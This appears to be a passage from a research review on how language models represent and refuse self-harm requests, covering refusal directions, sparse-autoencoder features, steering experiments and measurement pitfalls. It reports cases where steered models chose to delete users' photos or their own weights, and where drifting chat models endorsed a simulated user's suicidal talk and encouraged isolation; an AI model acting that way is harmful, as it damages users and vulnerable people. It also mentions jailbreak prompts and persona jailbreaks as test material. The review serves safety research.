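The samples also have to be much larger than in *Death by a Thousand Directions*. By a standard approximation, a true AUC of 0.75 measured on ten texts per group has a standard error of about 0.11, so the 95% range is roughly 0.53 to 0.97, too wide to distinguish the three answers. With 100 texts per group, the range narrows to 0.68 to 0.82. It would help to compute the specific direction twice, from separate halves of the texts. If the two versions have a cosine near zero, what remains after removing the shared part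 is mostly noise.

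## Whether self-harm requests have their own refusal direction

A model could represent self-harm and burglary differently and still refuse requests about both in the same way. Finding a separate harmfulness direction for self-harm would therefore not show that self-harm has its own refusal direction. The studies in this section examined other kinds of refusal, but their results suggest that a refusal direction for self-harm would be measurably different from the others and have much the same effect on how often a model refuses.

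### From one direction to several

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) identified a direction in the residual stream that made chat models refuse harmless requests when strengthened and refuse fewer harmful ones when weakened. If refusal depended on only one direction, self-harm requests couldn't have their own. But Joad and colleagues point out that the earlier research treated all safety violations as one class, so it couldn't detect differences between them.

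Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found several directions that influence refusal, and "concept cones", each containing every direction that can be made by adding positive multiples of a few basic ones. They also showed that two directions at right angles aren't necessarily independent, because changing the activation along one can alter the effect of the other. A low cosine similarity between a self-harm refusal direction and other refusal directions would therefore not show that self-harm refusals use a separate mechanism.

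### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction for each of their 11 sets of prompts. Each direction is based on activations just before the reply begins, for 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 harmless ones. Seven sets concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. The other four contain requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, need abilities the model lacks, or treat the model as human.

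The typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 combine two groups that emerged when they clustered the directions. Averaging their results for Gemma-2-9B within and between the groups gives:

| Pairs of directions | Average cosine similarity | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Both from safety and policy sets | 0.71 | 0.39 to 0.92 |
| Both from the other four sets | 0.64 | 0.46 to 0.80 |
| One from each group | 0.42 | −0.06 to 0.72 |

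Self-harm requests would probably fit best with the safety and policy sets, so a self-harm direction with an average similarity of 0.7 to the other safety directions would be no more distinct than usual. An average of 0.4 would make it about as different from them as refusals of incomplete or impossible requests usually are.

Small samples don't explain the differences between directions. When Joad and colleagues recomputed a direction from another sample of the same set, the cosine between the two versions was typically at least 0.95. Overlap between the samples explains some of this agreement, since two samples of 32 from the 50 hate-speech prompts must share at least 14. But the cosine also reached 0.99 for the much larger crime set.

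Subject matter is harder to rule out as the reason the directions differ. In the simple model of shared and specific components, two directions have a cosine of 0.7 when the specific component is about 65% as long as the shared one. If the specific component represented only topic, the model would have one refusal mechanism, and the directions would differ because the prompts are about different things.

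To test this explanation, Joad and colleagues sorted the prompts into 18 subject domains and found that every set covered many of them. They also rewrote the prompts in a set to keep the subject but invite another kind of refusal, then steered Gemma with the new direction. Rewriting safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals that cited inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. The other five rewrites changed the number of refusals of the intended kind by between −3 and +7. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing, but this is weak evidence because only one of the six rewrites had a large effect. Sorting prompts by subject also wouldn't help with self-harm, because a set of self-harm requests has one subject by design.

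Some of the similarity among the directions for five of the seven safety sets may also reflect differences between datasets. In these five sets, the harmful prompts came from different datasets than the harmless ones, and the average cosine among their directions was 0.83. Another set took both kinds of prompt from the same dataset, and its direction had an average cosine of only 0.65 with those five.

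It is also unclear how far these directions represent refusal, because the prompts that the model refuses are harmful and the ones it answers are harmless. Joad and colleagues computed another direction by comparing harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused with harmless prompts that it answered. Its cosine similarity with the main direction was only about 0.10, although it rose to 0.39 in a comparison with a smaller dataset. They conclude that the main direction reflects the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts more than refusal in general, which fits the earlier evidence that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately.

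Refusing to respond when a user discloses self-harm is more like wrongly refusing a harmless prompt than like refusing to help with a burglary. To find a refusal direction for self-harm, researchers should compare self-harm requests that the model refuses with similar ones that it answers. If they compared the refused requests with recipes or history questions, the direction would mix refusal with harmfulness and topic.

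### Self-harm prompts in the existing sets

None of the 11 sets is dedicated to self-harm, and the discussion of subject domains mentions violence, politics, technology and health but not self-harm. The pools almost certainly included some self-harm requests, though. Joad and colleagues drew on 440 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that models should decline. The benchmark's 440 basic prompts include at least ten about suicide and self-harm, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*.

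If all ten self-harm prompts were in the crime pool of 190, a random sample of 32 would include one or two of them on average. That is far too few to show whether self-harm has its own refusal direction. Even all ten would be too few to compute such a direction reliably, so a proper test would need more self-harm prompts.

### Similar effects from different directions

The directions look most alike when they are used for steering. Joad and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B along each of the 11 directions and counted refusals on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. At the steering strengths used for the main results, the models usually refused more than 90% of both. The clearest exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which led Llama to refuse 65% to 70% of prompts and Qwen 47% to 50%.

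When the model refuses nearly every prompt, differences between the directions are hard to see, so the results at lower strengths are more informative. Steering Gemma along the crime direction at a strength of 30 made it refuse 98% of harmful prompts and 66% of harmless ones. With the direction for requests that treat the model as human, it took a strength of 60 to reach the same 66%, and the model then refused every harmful prompt. The two directions therefore work at different strengths but give nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless prompts.

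At the lowest strength of steering towards refusal, Gemma refused only 20% to 29% of the harmless prompts, even though Joad and colleagues chose the test prompts so that the unsteered model would refuse half of each kind. Adding a refusal direction shouldn't make a model refuse less, so the labels used to choose the prompts probably don't match those used to score the replies. We can still compare the directions with each other, because they were all tested on the same prompts, but not with the 50% baseline.

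The wording of the refusals varied more. In Gemma, steering with the direction for requests that treat the model as human produced refusals that cited the model's limitations, while steering with the safety directions mostly produced refusals that cited harm or ethics. The classification had no category for supportive refusals, so it would have missed the difference most relevant to self-harm.

Some steered replies did contain supportive language, although the test prompts for these examples asked how to steal money from an old lady and why the model had hit the user. Steering with the XSTest direction produced a reply that urged the user to seek help if they felt depressed or suicidal. A reply steered with the crime direction also suggested getting help. These are single examples, but they show that crisis-support language can appear when the prompt doesn't mention self-harm. Such language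 in a steered reply would therefore be weak evidence that the direction is specific to self-harm.

Joad and colleagues attribute the similar effects to a core of SAE features that all 11 kinds of refusal share. For each kind, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. They report that all 11 kinds had between 878 and 893 of their top 1,000 features in common, depending on the layer. This contradicts their pairwise results, in which some pairs shared only 731 to 787 features, because any feature common to all 11 must also be common to every pair.

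Even the lower numbers may be inflated. Only about 90 features are active on a typical token in the layer 20 SAE, so a few dozen prompts may not activate 1,000 features more often than the harmless prompts do. Features that were never active would then fill the rest of each list, and a sorting program could easily put the same ones in every list. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for a shared core. It reports 7 features in Gemma-2-2B and 10 in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered for refusals across seven categories of harm.

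The features outside the core were labelled with particular subjects or types of request, such as harassment, help with crimes and transcribing audio. None of the labels that Joad and colleagues list is about self-harm. The labels also depended on the prompts used to write them. GPT-4 labelled one feature as harmful public communications based on the combined prompts, but as unsupported media based on another set. A feature that seemed specific to refusing self-harm requests could likewise turn out to have a wider role.

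### Changing the wording of a refusal

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* tests whether a direction can change how Gemma-2-9B refuses while the model keeps refusing. The harmful prompts concern controlled substances and weapons, and a second group asks about the model itself, for example about its system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions). The researchers added the average difference between harmful and neutral prompts to the activations for ten prompts about the model, at several strengths. At α = 1, they added exactly the full difference. The researchers counted words and phrases related to harm in the replies and repeated the experiment with random directions of the same strength:

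| Strength (α) | Harm-related phrases per 100 tokens |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 |
| 0.5 | 3.95 |
| 1.0 | 7.11 |
| 1.5 | 9.50 |
| 2.0 | 10.37 |

Random directions gave between 1.13 and 2.16 phrases per 100 tokens, so the increase isn't a general effect of disturbing the model. All ten replies at the highest strength had at least 3.8, so the increase wasn't due to a few unusual replies either. The refusal rate stayed above 80%. A similar increase occurred in Gemma-2-2B, from 1.72 to 6.37 at a strength of 1.

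The decision to refuse may have changed more than this suggests. The refusal rate also counted deflections, in which the model avoids the question without formally declining, and these made up about a third of the unsteered replies to questions about the model. The count of harm-related phrases included "I cannot provide", so it would rise if deflections became formal refusals, even if the model said nothing more about harm. Reporting that phrase separately would show how much it contributed.

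In the opposite test, the researchers added the direction for questions about the model to harmful prompts. Phrases such as "as an AI" rose from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. This increase was about a third as large as the one in the first test in absolute terms, and larger in proportion to the baseline, although *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* describes the effect as an order of magnitude smaller. The two tests count different lists of phrases, so neither comparison is good evidence of which direction is stronger.

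The study had no self-harm category, but it makes it plausible that a direction could carry the supportive wording of self-harm refusals. Its design could also be used to test this. Researchers could compute a direction from refused self-harm requests, add it to the model's activations on burglary requests that it already refuses, and count expressions of concern and referrals to help. The controls should include both random directions and directions from other harms, because Joad and colleagues obtained supportive language without a self-harm direction.

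### How models refuse self-harm requests

Evidence from replies alone is stronger. Li and colleagues gave 200 harmful prompts in 14 categories to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Qwen, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6. Four of the 16 are other models on the list with step-by-step reasoning switched on, so there are 12 different models. They used GPT-5.5 to label the 3,200 responses for features such as apology, empathy and negative stance (explicitly presenting the request as wrong).

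When Li and colleagues grouped the categories by the style of the refusals, suicide and self-harm formed its own cluster. These refusals had the most empathy and apology and the least negative stance, but about 40% still had a negative stance. The researchers consider this a problem because people at risk may already feel ashamed, and they cite clinical guidance that recommends a nonjudgmental attitude.

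The 40% figure is imprecise because only 15 of the 200 prompts concerned suicide and self-harm. The 16 models refused these prompts roughly 218 times. The 95% margin of error would be about 7 percentage points if those refusals were independent, and about 25 points if all models responded to the same prompt in the same way, since the effective sample would then be 15. The true margin is somewhere in between. GPT-5.5's coding of the refusals is also imperfect, though its labels for negative stance matched the human coders' in 91% of the refusals used to check it.

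Empathy also appeared in refusals on topics other than self-harm, including 23% of those about sex-related crimes and 8% of those about hate. Some of these replies suggested that a person asking how to hurt someone else should see a mental health professional. Li and colleagues argue that such concern can be judgmental, because it treats the request as a sign of illness. Counting supportive phrases would therefore mix sympathy for someone at risk with a rebuke to someone who is dangerous.

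### From a distinct style to a distinct representation

Replies can form a separate cluster without a separate refusal direction. The model could use one direction to decide whether to refuse and take the topic from the prompt when choosing its words, since later tokens in a transformer can draw on earlier ones. Refusals about self-harm would then mention crisis lines because of the prompt's topic, much as refusals about malware mention computer security. Intellectual property also formed its own cluster in the study by Li and colleagues. That cluster seems more likely to reflect the alternatives a model can offer than a special mechanism for refusing copyright requests.

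Sometimes the supportive part is just added to a standard refusal. GPT-4o refused with almost the same sentence in most cases, but occasionally expressed sympathy first when the request was emotional. Refusal style can also change quickly with training. In OpenAI and Anthropic models, the share of refusals with an apology fell from more than 90% in early 2024 to between 0% and 4% in early 2026.

To link style to an internal category, researchers would need to measure both in the same model. They could first compare self-harm requests that use similar words but receive different replies, some supportive and some judgmental. If activation along a proposed self-harm direction predicted which kind of reply each request received, the direction would carry information about style beyond the topic. Adding that direction while the model refuses requests about other subjects should then make the refusals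 more supportive, and more so than adding a direction computed from harmless texts about self-harm. This comparison is essential because mentioning self-harm might be enough to make a model offer a crisis line.

Such a study is possible because the 12 models whose style Li and colleagues measured include Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models with published weights. The models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show the most developed styles, but outside researchers can't inspect their activations.

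### Whether refusal is the right outcome for disclosures

Refusal rate is a sensible measure for requests, where the model should withhold information, but it can be misleading for disclosures, which may contain nothing to refuse. A low rate could mean that the model offered support or that it ignored the disclosure. If the rate is high, the model may have turned people away, or the classifier may have mistaken support for refusal.

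Li and colleagues, for example, count any response that doesn't deliver what the user requested as non-compliance. They coded one response to a suicidal user this way although it expressed sympathy and recommended a crisis line without any words of refusal. This rule is reasonable for their purpose, but it means the 91% non-compliance rate for self-harm prompts includes supportive replies as well as blunt refusals.

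The WildGuard classifier, which Joad and colleagues used to identify refusals, has a similar difficulty. It matched the human label on 96% of the replies on which all three annotators agreed. Where the annotators disagreed, many of the replies asked for clarification or stated a limitation before giving partial help, and the classifier tended to label these as refusals. A good reply to a disclosure may do both, for example by asking whether the person is safe and saying that a chatbot can't replace a counsellor.

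In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 8,019 prompts and responses, including 2,578 about suicide and self-harm. They also wrote instructions for a model to decline gently, suggest a coping step, recommend outside help and end supportively. An AI judge scored replies from Qwen 3.5 27B on refusal, psychological grounding, referral to outside help and relevance. The instructions raised the average score from 71.9 to 92.0 out of 100 on 500 test prompts, a fifth of them about suicide and self-harm.

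Refusal still makes up a quarter of the score. If someone disclosed self-harm and the reply met the other three criteria perfectly but refused nothing, it would get 75 out of 100, so adding a refusal raises the score even when the person has made no request. The judge's agreement with two human raters was also only moderate to substantial (0.57 and 0.61 after correcting for chance).

Training the model on the responses made refusals and referrals nearly universal, but it also made the replies less relevant. Barmina and colleagues used just 14 handwritten responses for all 8,019 prompts, so the model may have learned to give a standard answer whatever the person said. A measure based only on refusals and referrals would have shown this as an improvement.

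The direction researchers find also depends on which responses they compare. Comparing refused disclosures with answered ones gives a direction for turning people away, while comparing supportive replies with dismissive ones could give a direction for support. These directions may not be opposites, since a model can decline a dangerous request and keep talking to the person who made it.

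## Steering on self-harm features and measuring the effect

Steering tests whether a self-harm direction or feature influences the model's replies. Almost any large change to the activations will alter the replies, so the researcher has to decide beforehand which changes in the replies would count as evidence.

### Four outcomes

Steering on a self-harm feature could change at least four things:

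| Outcome | How to measure it | What could imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about suicide | Share of replies to neutral prompts that raise the subject | A feature for the word "suicide" |
| Recognising risk in a user | Share of disclosures, and of harmless messages, in which the model identifies risk | A tendency to see risk in every message |
| Giving a supportive answer | Human ratings of replies to disclosures, without knowing which were steered | The same crisis-line notice in every reply |
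| Refusing | Share of requests, and of harmless prompts, that the model declines | Garbled text that a classifier labels as refusal |

A model's sensitivity to self-harm and the quality of its responses can move in opposite directions. For example, a model that brings up suicide in a soup recipe has become worse, and one that turns away someone who discloses self-harm may still have recognised the risk.

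Recognition is the hardest to measure, because steering usually adds the same vector to every text. If r has length one, the score of a steered text along r is

s' = (x + αr) · r = s + α

Every score rises by α whether or not the writer is at risk, so the gap between the groups and the spread within them stay the same at that layer. Steering may still push more texts past whatever threshold the later layers apply, but then false alarms rise along with correct detections. A measure called d′ separates a better detector from a more trigger-happy one:

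d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of at-risk messages that the model flags, F is the share of harmless messages that it flags, and z is the inverse of Φ. If an unsteered model flags 60% of at-risk messages and 5% of harmless ones, its d′ is 0.25 + 1.64 = 1.89. If steering raises these shares to 90% and 30%, d′ is 1.28 + 0.52 = 1.80. The steered model flags many more at-risk messages but is no better at distinguishing them from harmless ones.

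### Strengthening a suicide feature

*pSAE-chiatry* reports that strengthening one of the suicide features found in Gemma-2-2B changed the model's behaviour. This was only a proof of concept, and the change could be any of the four outcomes.

Talking about suicide seems the most likely effect, because adding a feature's direction raises the scores of the tokens that feature promotes. Gemma-2-2B normally refers to the base model, which continues text and was not trained as an assistant. If the author steered that version, the experiment could hardly have measured support or refusal.

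*pSAE-chiatry* recommends that future research amplify helpful features and suppress harmful ones, but it isn't obvious whether a suicide feature is helpful or harmful. Suppressing it might stop a model from mentioning suicide unprompted, but if the feature is also active when users disclose suicidal thoughts, the model may need it to detect those disclosures. In that case, suppression would make replies look safer on any measure that counts mentions of suicide, while making the model less able to help. Tests of suppression therefore need to include disclosures as well as neutral prompts.

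### Choosing a feature, layer and strength

A feature chosen by its label may not have the expected effect when steered, because the label describes the texts on which the feature is active. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) strengthened a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" in Qwen3-1.7B. Going by the label, this should have produced more statements that the speaker is only an AI, but the rate of such statements on questions about the model's identity fell from 87.5% to zero at the highest strength. At half that strength, the model adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of these replies were fully coherent. Suppressing a similar feature in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B replaced the disclaimers with a collective "we", and the text stayed coherent.

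A feature labelled "suicidal thoughts" could produce talk of suicide at one steering strength and general gloom or a helpline script at another, so researchers need to test more than one strength to detect the difference.

The choice of steering layer matters because later layers have to process the change. Neuronpedia's layer-25 feature for suicide and mental health crises would be a poor choice for testing recognition, because layer 25 is the last layer of Gemma-2-2B and no later layer can reinterpret the user's message. Most of Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros's self-harm probes also did best in the last layer, so the layer where self-harm is easiest to detect may be the worst one to steer.

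*The Pain Axis* steered at an earlier layer than the one where its direction separated texts best. At the best-separating layer, the direction was only about 10% as long as a typical activation, and the researchers considered that layer too late for steering to have any effect. At the earlier layer, the ratio was about 60%. Using a similar ratio in every model also makes the steering strengths roughly comparable.

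Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured average activation lengths on prompt tokens of 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B, so a strength of 10 is substantial in Llama and negligible in Qwen. If the added vector has length c and is at right angles to an activation of length L, the activation becomes longer by a factor of

√(1 + (c/L)²)

and its cosine similarity with the original activation is one divided by the same number. In Qwen, c = 1,000 gives a factor of 1.18 and a cosine of 0.84 for an average prompt token. Tokens in the model's own replies have shorter activations, averaging about 840, so the same vector gives a factor of 1.55 and a cosine of 0.64. Steering at a fixed strength thus disturbs the reply more than the prompt.

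The next step is to plot each outcome against steering strength, preferably expressed as c/L, varying the strength in small steps and in both directions. In *The Pain Axis*, increasing the strength moved the output of all 25 models from vague discomfort to statements of worthlessness and finally to repetition or nonsense. Some models broke down at a strength of 1 and others only at 2 or 3. In a later experiment with one model, half the chosen strength left most behaviour nearly unchanged, while 1.5 times the chosen strength made the answers depend on the order of the options. Because the usable range can be this narrow, a researcher who picks the strength with the most impressive results should confirm them on new prompts.

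### Comparing with other directions

In *The Pain Axis*, researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 chat models to stop denying that they feel pain, steered them along the pain direction and had them choose between two buttons. The steered models chose to delete the user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% without steering. The 32-billion-parameter model deleted the user's photos as often as its own weights (75% each when the other button did nothing), which the researchers interpret as a breakdown in avoiding harm of any kind, including harm to others. The experiment doesn't measure how a model responds to a person at risk of self-harm. The pain direction would also be poor at detecting such a person, because it was less active when users described their own suffering than in ordinary conversation (average standardised scores of −0.60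 and −0.35).

The controls themselves would be just as useful in a self-harm experiment. The researchers repeated the choices with random directions and with directions for fear and sadness, all of the same length as the pain direction. These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter model:

| Choice | Unsteered | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
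| Delete its own weights, or do nothing | 5% | 21% | 9% | 58% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |

Steering with random directions raised every rate, so comparing a steered model only with an unsteered one would overstate how much of the effect is specific to pain. The sadness direction had much of the effect of the pain direction when the alternative was to do nothing, and the difference became large only when the alternative was a harmless action. Sadness is an even more important control for self-harm, because many disclosures are sad. If a sadness direction made a model as supportive as the self-harm feature did, the effect would not be specific to self-harm. For refusal, the natural control is a general harmfulness direction, since directions derived from very different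 kinds of refusal raise refusal rates similarly.

A handful of random directions isn't enough. If k out of B random directions do at least as well as the direction of interest, the chance of so good a rank for a direction that is no different from the random ones is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

Ranking a steering direction against ten random ones can't give a p-value below 1/11, or 0.09, however many prompts the experiment uses. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 random directions. In the two larger models, *The Pain Axis* compared the pain direction with ten pooled random directions, scenario by scenario, and found p-values from 0.02 down to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ on five harmful buttons that also promised relief. It then tested 100 random directions in the 32-billion-parameter model, and 22 did at least as well as the pain direction across those buttons, which gives p = 0.23. The effect held up much better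 on four choices with no promise of relief, where at most five of the 100 matched the pain direction.

They also asked which button was better to press and which was worse. The steered model named the harmful button both times on 52% of prompts, so its choices showed a tendency to name that button rather than a preference for harm. For self-harm, researchers could ask a steered model whether a user seems at risk and, separately, whether the user seems safe. If it answers yes to both, steering has changed how it answers questions without improving its judgement of the user.

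### Fluency, ability and side effects

A steered model can produce fewer harmful replies only because it has become worse at everything. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that strengthening the features involved in refusal made a model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training, in both single messages and longer conversations. The steering also lowered performance on several benchmarks, even when the inputs were safe. A model that is harder to misuse but understands less could be worse for someone in crisis.

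How much steering reduces accuracy depends on the model and the direction. In *The Pain Axis*, the steered 32-billion-parameter model answered 138 of 200 factual questions correctly, compared with 137 without steering. It also scored 99.6% on simple questions with two options. The steered 72-billion-parameter model scored 76.5% on those two-option questions, down from 100% without steering. Some of its harmful choices could therefore reflect general difficulty choosing between two options.

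Automatic fluency checks, which usually test for repeated loops and abnormal lengths, can also miss damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found settings in which these checks detected no breakdown, although the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. A model that answered every disclosure with the same few consoling words could pass such checks. Measuring vocabulary across replies and reading a sample would catch this.

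Suppressing several features at once can also damage a model's output. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied three features in Qwen3-1.7B related to philosophy, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three turned them into sentence templates filled with placeholders. With all three suppressed, a strict automatic check found placeholders in 7 of 72 replies, compared with 6 of 2,400 when random directions distorted the activations by the same amount, so the total amount of distortion doesn't explain the damage.

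Switching off all of a model's suicide features could impair abilities that have nothing to do with suicide, because the features may jointly support those abilities. The combined steering vector also gets longer as the researcher suppresses more features. If n features are at right angles and the researcher subtracts each at strength c, the combined vector has length c√n, so suppressing nine features changes the activation three times as much as suppressing one. A fair control uses random vectors of the same combined length.

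It would be useful to know which features are likely to cause side effects before steering with them. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to forecast this for 300 features in each of four models. One measure was stability. For text i, let Δᵢ be the change that steering causes in the scores of all possible next tokens, and let Δ̄ be the average of these changes over the texts. Then

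stability = average of |cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)|

A value near 1 means that the feature changes the scores along nearly the same line in every text. The other measure, collateral spread, was the number of features in a later layer that change noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the token scores.

Duan predicted both stability and collateral spread from statistics that require no steering, such as how crowded the dictionary is around a feature's direction and how broadly the feature affects the vocabulary. These predictions beat simpler ones based only on how often or how strongly a feature is active, but they were weakest in Gemma-2-2B, the model used in *pSAE-chiatry*. Choosing features by their predicted side effects improved both measures in GPT-2 small, only stability in Pythia-70M and only collateral spread in Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma-2-2B, it partly improved collateral spread. The predictions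 could help shorten a list of self-harm features, but they can't replace measuring the side effects. Duan used texts from Wikipedia and added each feature's direction only once, at the final token, so side effects could be quite different in a long conversation with a distressed person under stronger steering.

### Steering towards harmless replies

In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) used steering that targeted harmful content in general, and scored the steered replies for self-harm content. Morise had a language model with relatively weak safety training write 7,916 unsafe and 7,916 safe replies to the same 3,958 harmful prompts, then used an SAE on layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to measure how often each feature was active on each set.

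The method compares two sets of texts by how well each feature's activity reveals which set a text came from. If a feature is active on a share p of one set and a share q of the other, this information is

j = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). A feature that is equally common in both sets gives 0 bits, and one that is always active in one set and never in the other gives 1 bit. With shares of 50% and 10%, j is about 0.15. Morise added j up over all the features and looked for a direction that would make the model's activations harder to distinguish from the safe replies and easier to distinguish from the unsafe ones.

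Morise then steered with a vector built from ten features on 100 jailbreak prompts. Another language model scored each reply from 0 to 5 on eleven aspects of safety, with 5 as the safest. The average self-harm score rose from 4.81 to 4.93. The last column of this table gives the share of the distance to a perfect 5 that steering removed:

| Type of content | Unsteered | Steered | Shortfall removed |
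|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 4.81 | 4.93 | 63% |
| Violence | 4.58 | 4.86 | 67% |
| Deception | 4.45 | 4.84 | 71% |
| Illegal activity | 4.51 | 4.89 | 78% |
| Hate speech | 4.83 | 4.97 | 82% |
| Passwords and other secrets | 4.07 | 4.11 | 4% |

The self-harm score improved by about the same proportion as the scores for most other types of content, as one would expect from a vector for harm in general. But the average rose by only 0.12 points. Over 100 replies that is 12 points in total, so three replies that went from 1 to 5 could account for all of it. Most jailbreak prompts probably have nothing to do with self-harm, which would explain why the unsteered score was already so high.

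The scale is also a poor measure of how well a model replies to a person at risk. Text with no self-harm content scores 5, and text that mentions negative emotions without a self-harm context scores 4. A blunt refusal would therefore score 5, while a reply that acknowledged someone's suicidal thoughts and asked whether they were safe might score lower because it mentions self-harm. The experiment measures the absence of harmful content under attack, but not whether steering helps a model recognise risk or respond supportively.

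Four of the ten features in the vector were active on harmful subjects or on phrases that announce compliance or refusal. The other six were active on phrases that manage the conversation, including ones that thank the user for sharing something or express understanding. Such phrases are what one would look for in a supportive reply, but someone searching for safety features by label would probably have passed over these six.

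Steering with a separate vector for each category of harm would be more informative than using a single vector for all harm. Researchers could compute one direction from unsafe and safe replies about self-harm, and others from replies about violence, fraud and other harms, then steer with each direction and score the replies in every category. If the self-harm direction improved self-harm replies much more than the other directions did, and had less effect on the other categories, that would be evidence for a mechanism specific to self-harm. The test prompts would have to include enough self-harm requests to leave room for improvement.

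### Stabilising the assistant persona

A model's replies to suicidal users can also change without steering on a self-harm feature. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how far chat models stay in their usual role as a helpful assistant. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer questions normally and while playing 275 other roles, such as a ghost or a consultant. They then subtracted the average activation during role-play from the average during normal answers. This gave a direction along which higher scores mean more assistant-like behaviour.

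They then simulated conversations in which another language model played the user. The models stayed close to the assistant role when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. The most recent user message was a good predictor of where the next reply would fall along the direction (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but a poor predictor of how far that reply would move from the previous one (R² of 0.10). Drift therefore seems to depend a lot on what the user has just said, and disclosures of emotional vulnerability were among the messages that led to it.

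Two of their case studies involve possible suicide risk. In one, the simulated user became attached to Llama, gave up talking to other people and eventually spoke of leaving the world behind. Llama endorsed the idea. In the other, Qwen promised to be the user's constant companion, encouraged their isolation and missed what may have been an allusion to suicide. In both conversations, the model's activations had moved away from the assistant end of the direction.

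Lu and colleagues countered the drift with a method they call activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the assistant direction scaled to length one, and τ is a threshold. If the score h · v is at least τ, the method leaves h unchanged. Otherwise, it adds just enough of v to raise the score to τ. For example, with v = (0.6, 0.8), h = (2, 3) and τ = 5, the score is 3.6. The method adds 1.4 × v, which gives (2.84, 4.12) and a score of exactly 5. Ordinary steering adds the same amount to every activation, including those already assistant-like.

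Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of scores across normal and role-playing replies, and applied it in eight layers of Qwen and sixteen layers of Llama. When they replayed the conversations with the same user messages, Llama's replies treated the suicidal statements as signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. Qwen's replies also encouraged the user to connect with others. Limiting the drift appears to have improved both recognition and support, though they don't claim that the new replies were the best possible.

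One explanation is that the models represented the risk but failed to act on it after drifting from the assistant role. A self-harm probe could test this. If its score was as high during the harmful replies as during the capped ones, the problem would lie in how the models used the information. A much lower score during the harmful replies would mean that drift had weakened the representation itself. Researchers should also check the cosine similarity between the assistant direction and a self-harm direction, since capping activations along one could shift them along the other if the directions overlap.

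The evidence on suicidal users still comes from only two conversations, both with simulated users. Replaying the same user messages makes the replies easy to compare, but a real person might have responded differently to a better answer. Lu and colleagues also seem to have checked the chosen settings against the case studies, so the case studies weren't a fully independent test. They don't report capping along random directions in these conversations, which would have shown whether other interventions of the same size also help.

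The larger experiment used jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a harmful persona. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without an overall loss on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Capping may preserve ability better than constant steering because it leaves many activations unchanged. However, Lu and colleagues tuned the layers and threshold to reduce harmful replies while preserving ability, so performance might drop somewhat on other tests.

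### Prompting as a baseline

Before steering on a self-harm feature, a developer could prompt the model to look for signs of risk and respond with care. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built AxBench, a benchmark that compares ways of making a model write about a chosen concept. On Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, prompting outperformed every steering method they tested, fine-tuning came second, and SAEs weren't competitive.

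Morise's results are more favourable to steering. In a task where the model had to ask one of seven kinds of question, such as asking for evidence or for alternatives, steering at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B beat a prompt on five of them. For questions about the scope of an argument, steering succeeded 92.5% of the time and the prompt 25.5%. However, the comparison favoured steering because Morise reported its best result from up to 34 combinations of strength and another setting for each kind of question. That selection could explain the smaller differences, but is unlikely to explain the 67-point difference. Steering may be useful when an instruction is hard to put into words or the model tends to misinterpret it.

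A steering experiment on self-harm should include a comparison with an unsteered model that is given a short instruction to watch for suicide risk. Such an instruction may not be hard to write, and the written instructions that Barmina and colleagues tested already made replies much more supportive. Researchers should tune the instruction's wording as carefully as the steering strength. They should also compare the two methods in long conversations, where a model can drift from its usual role and an instruction given at the start may have less effect.
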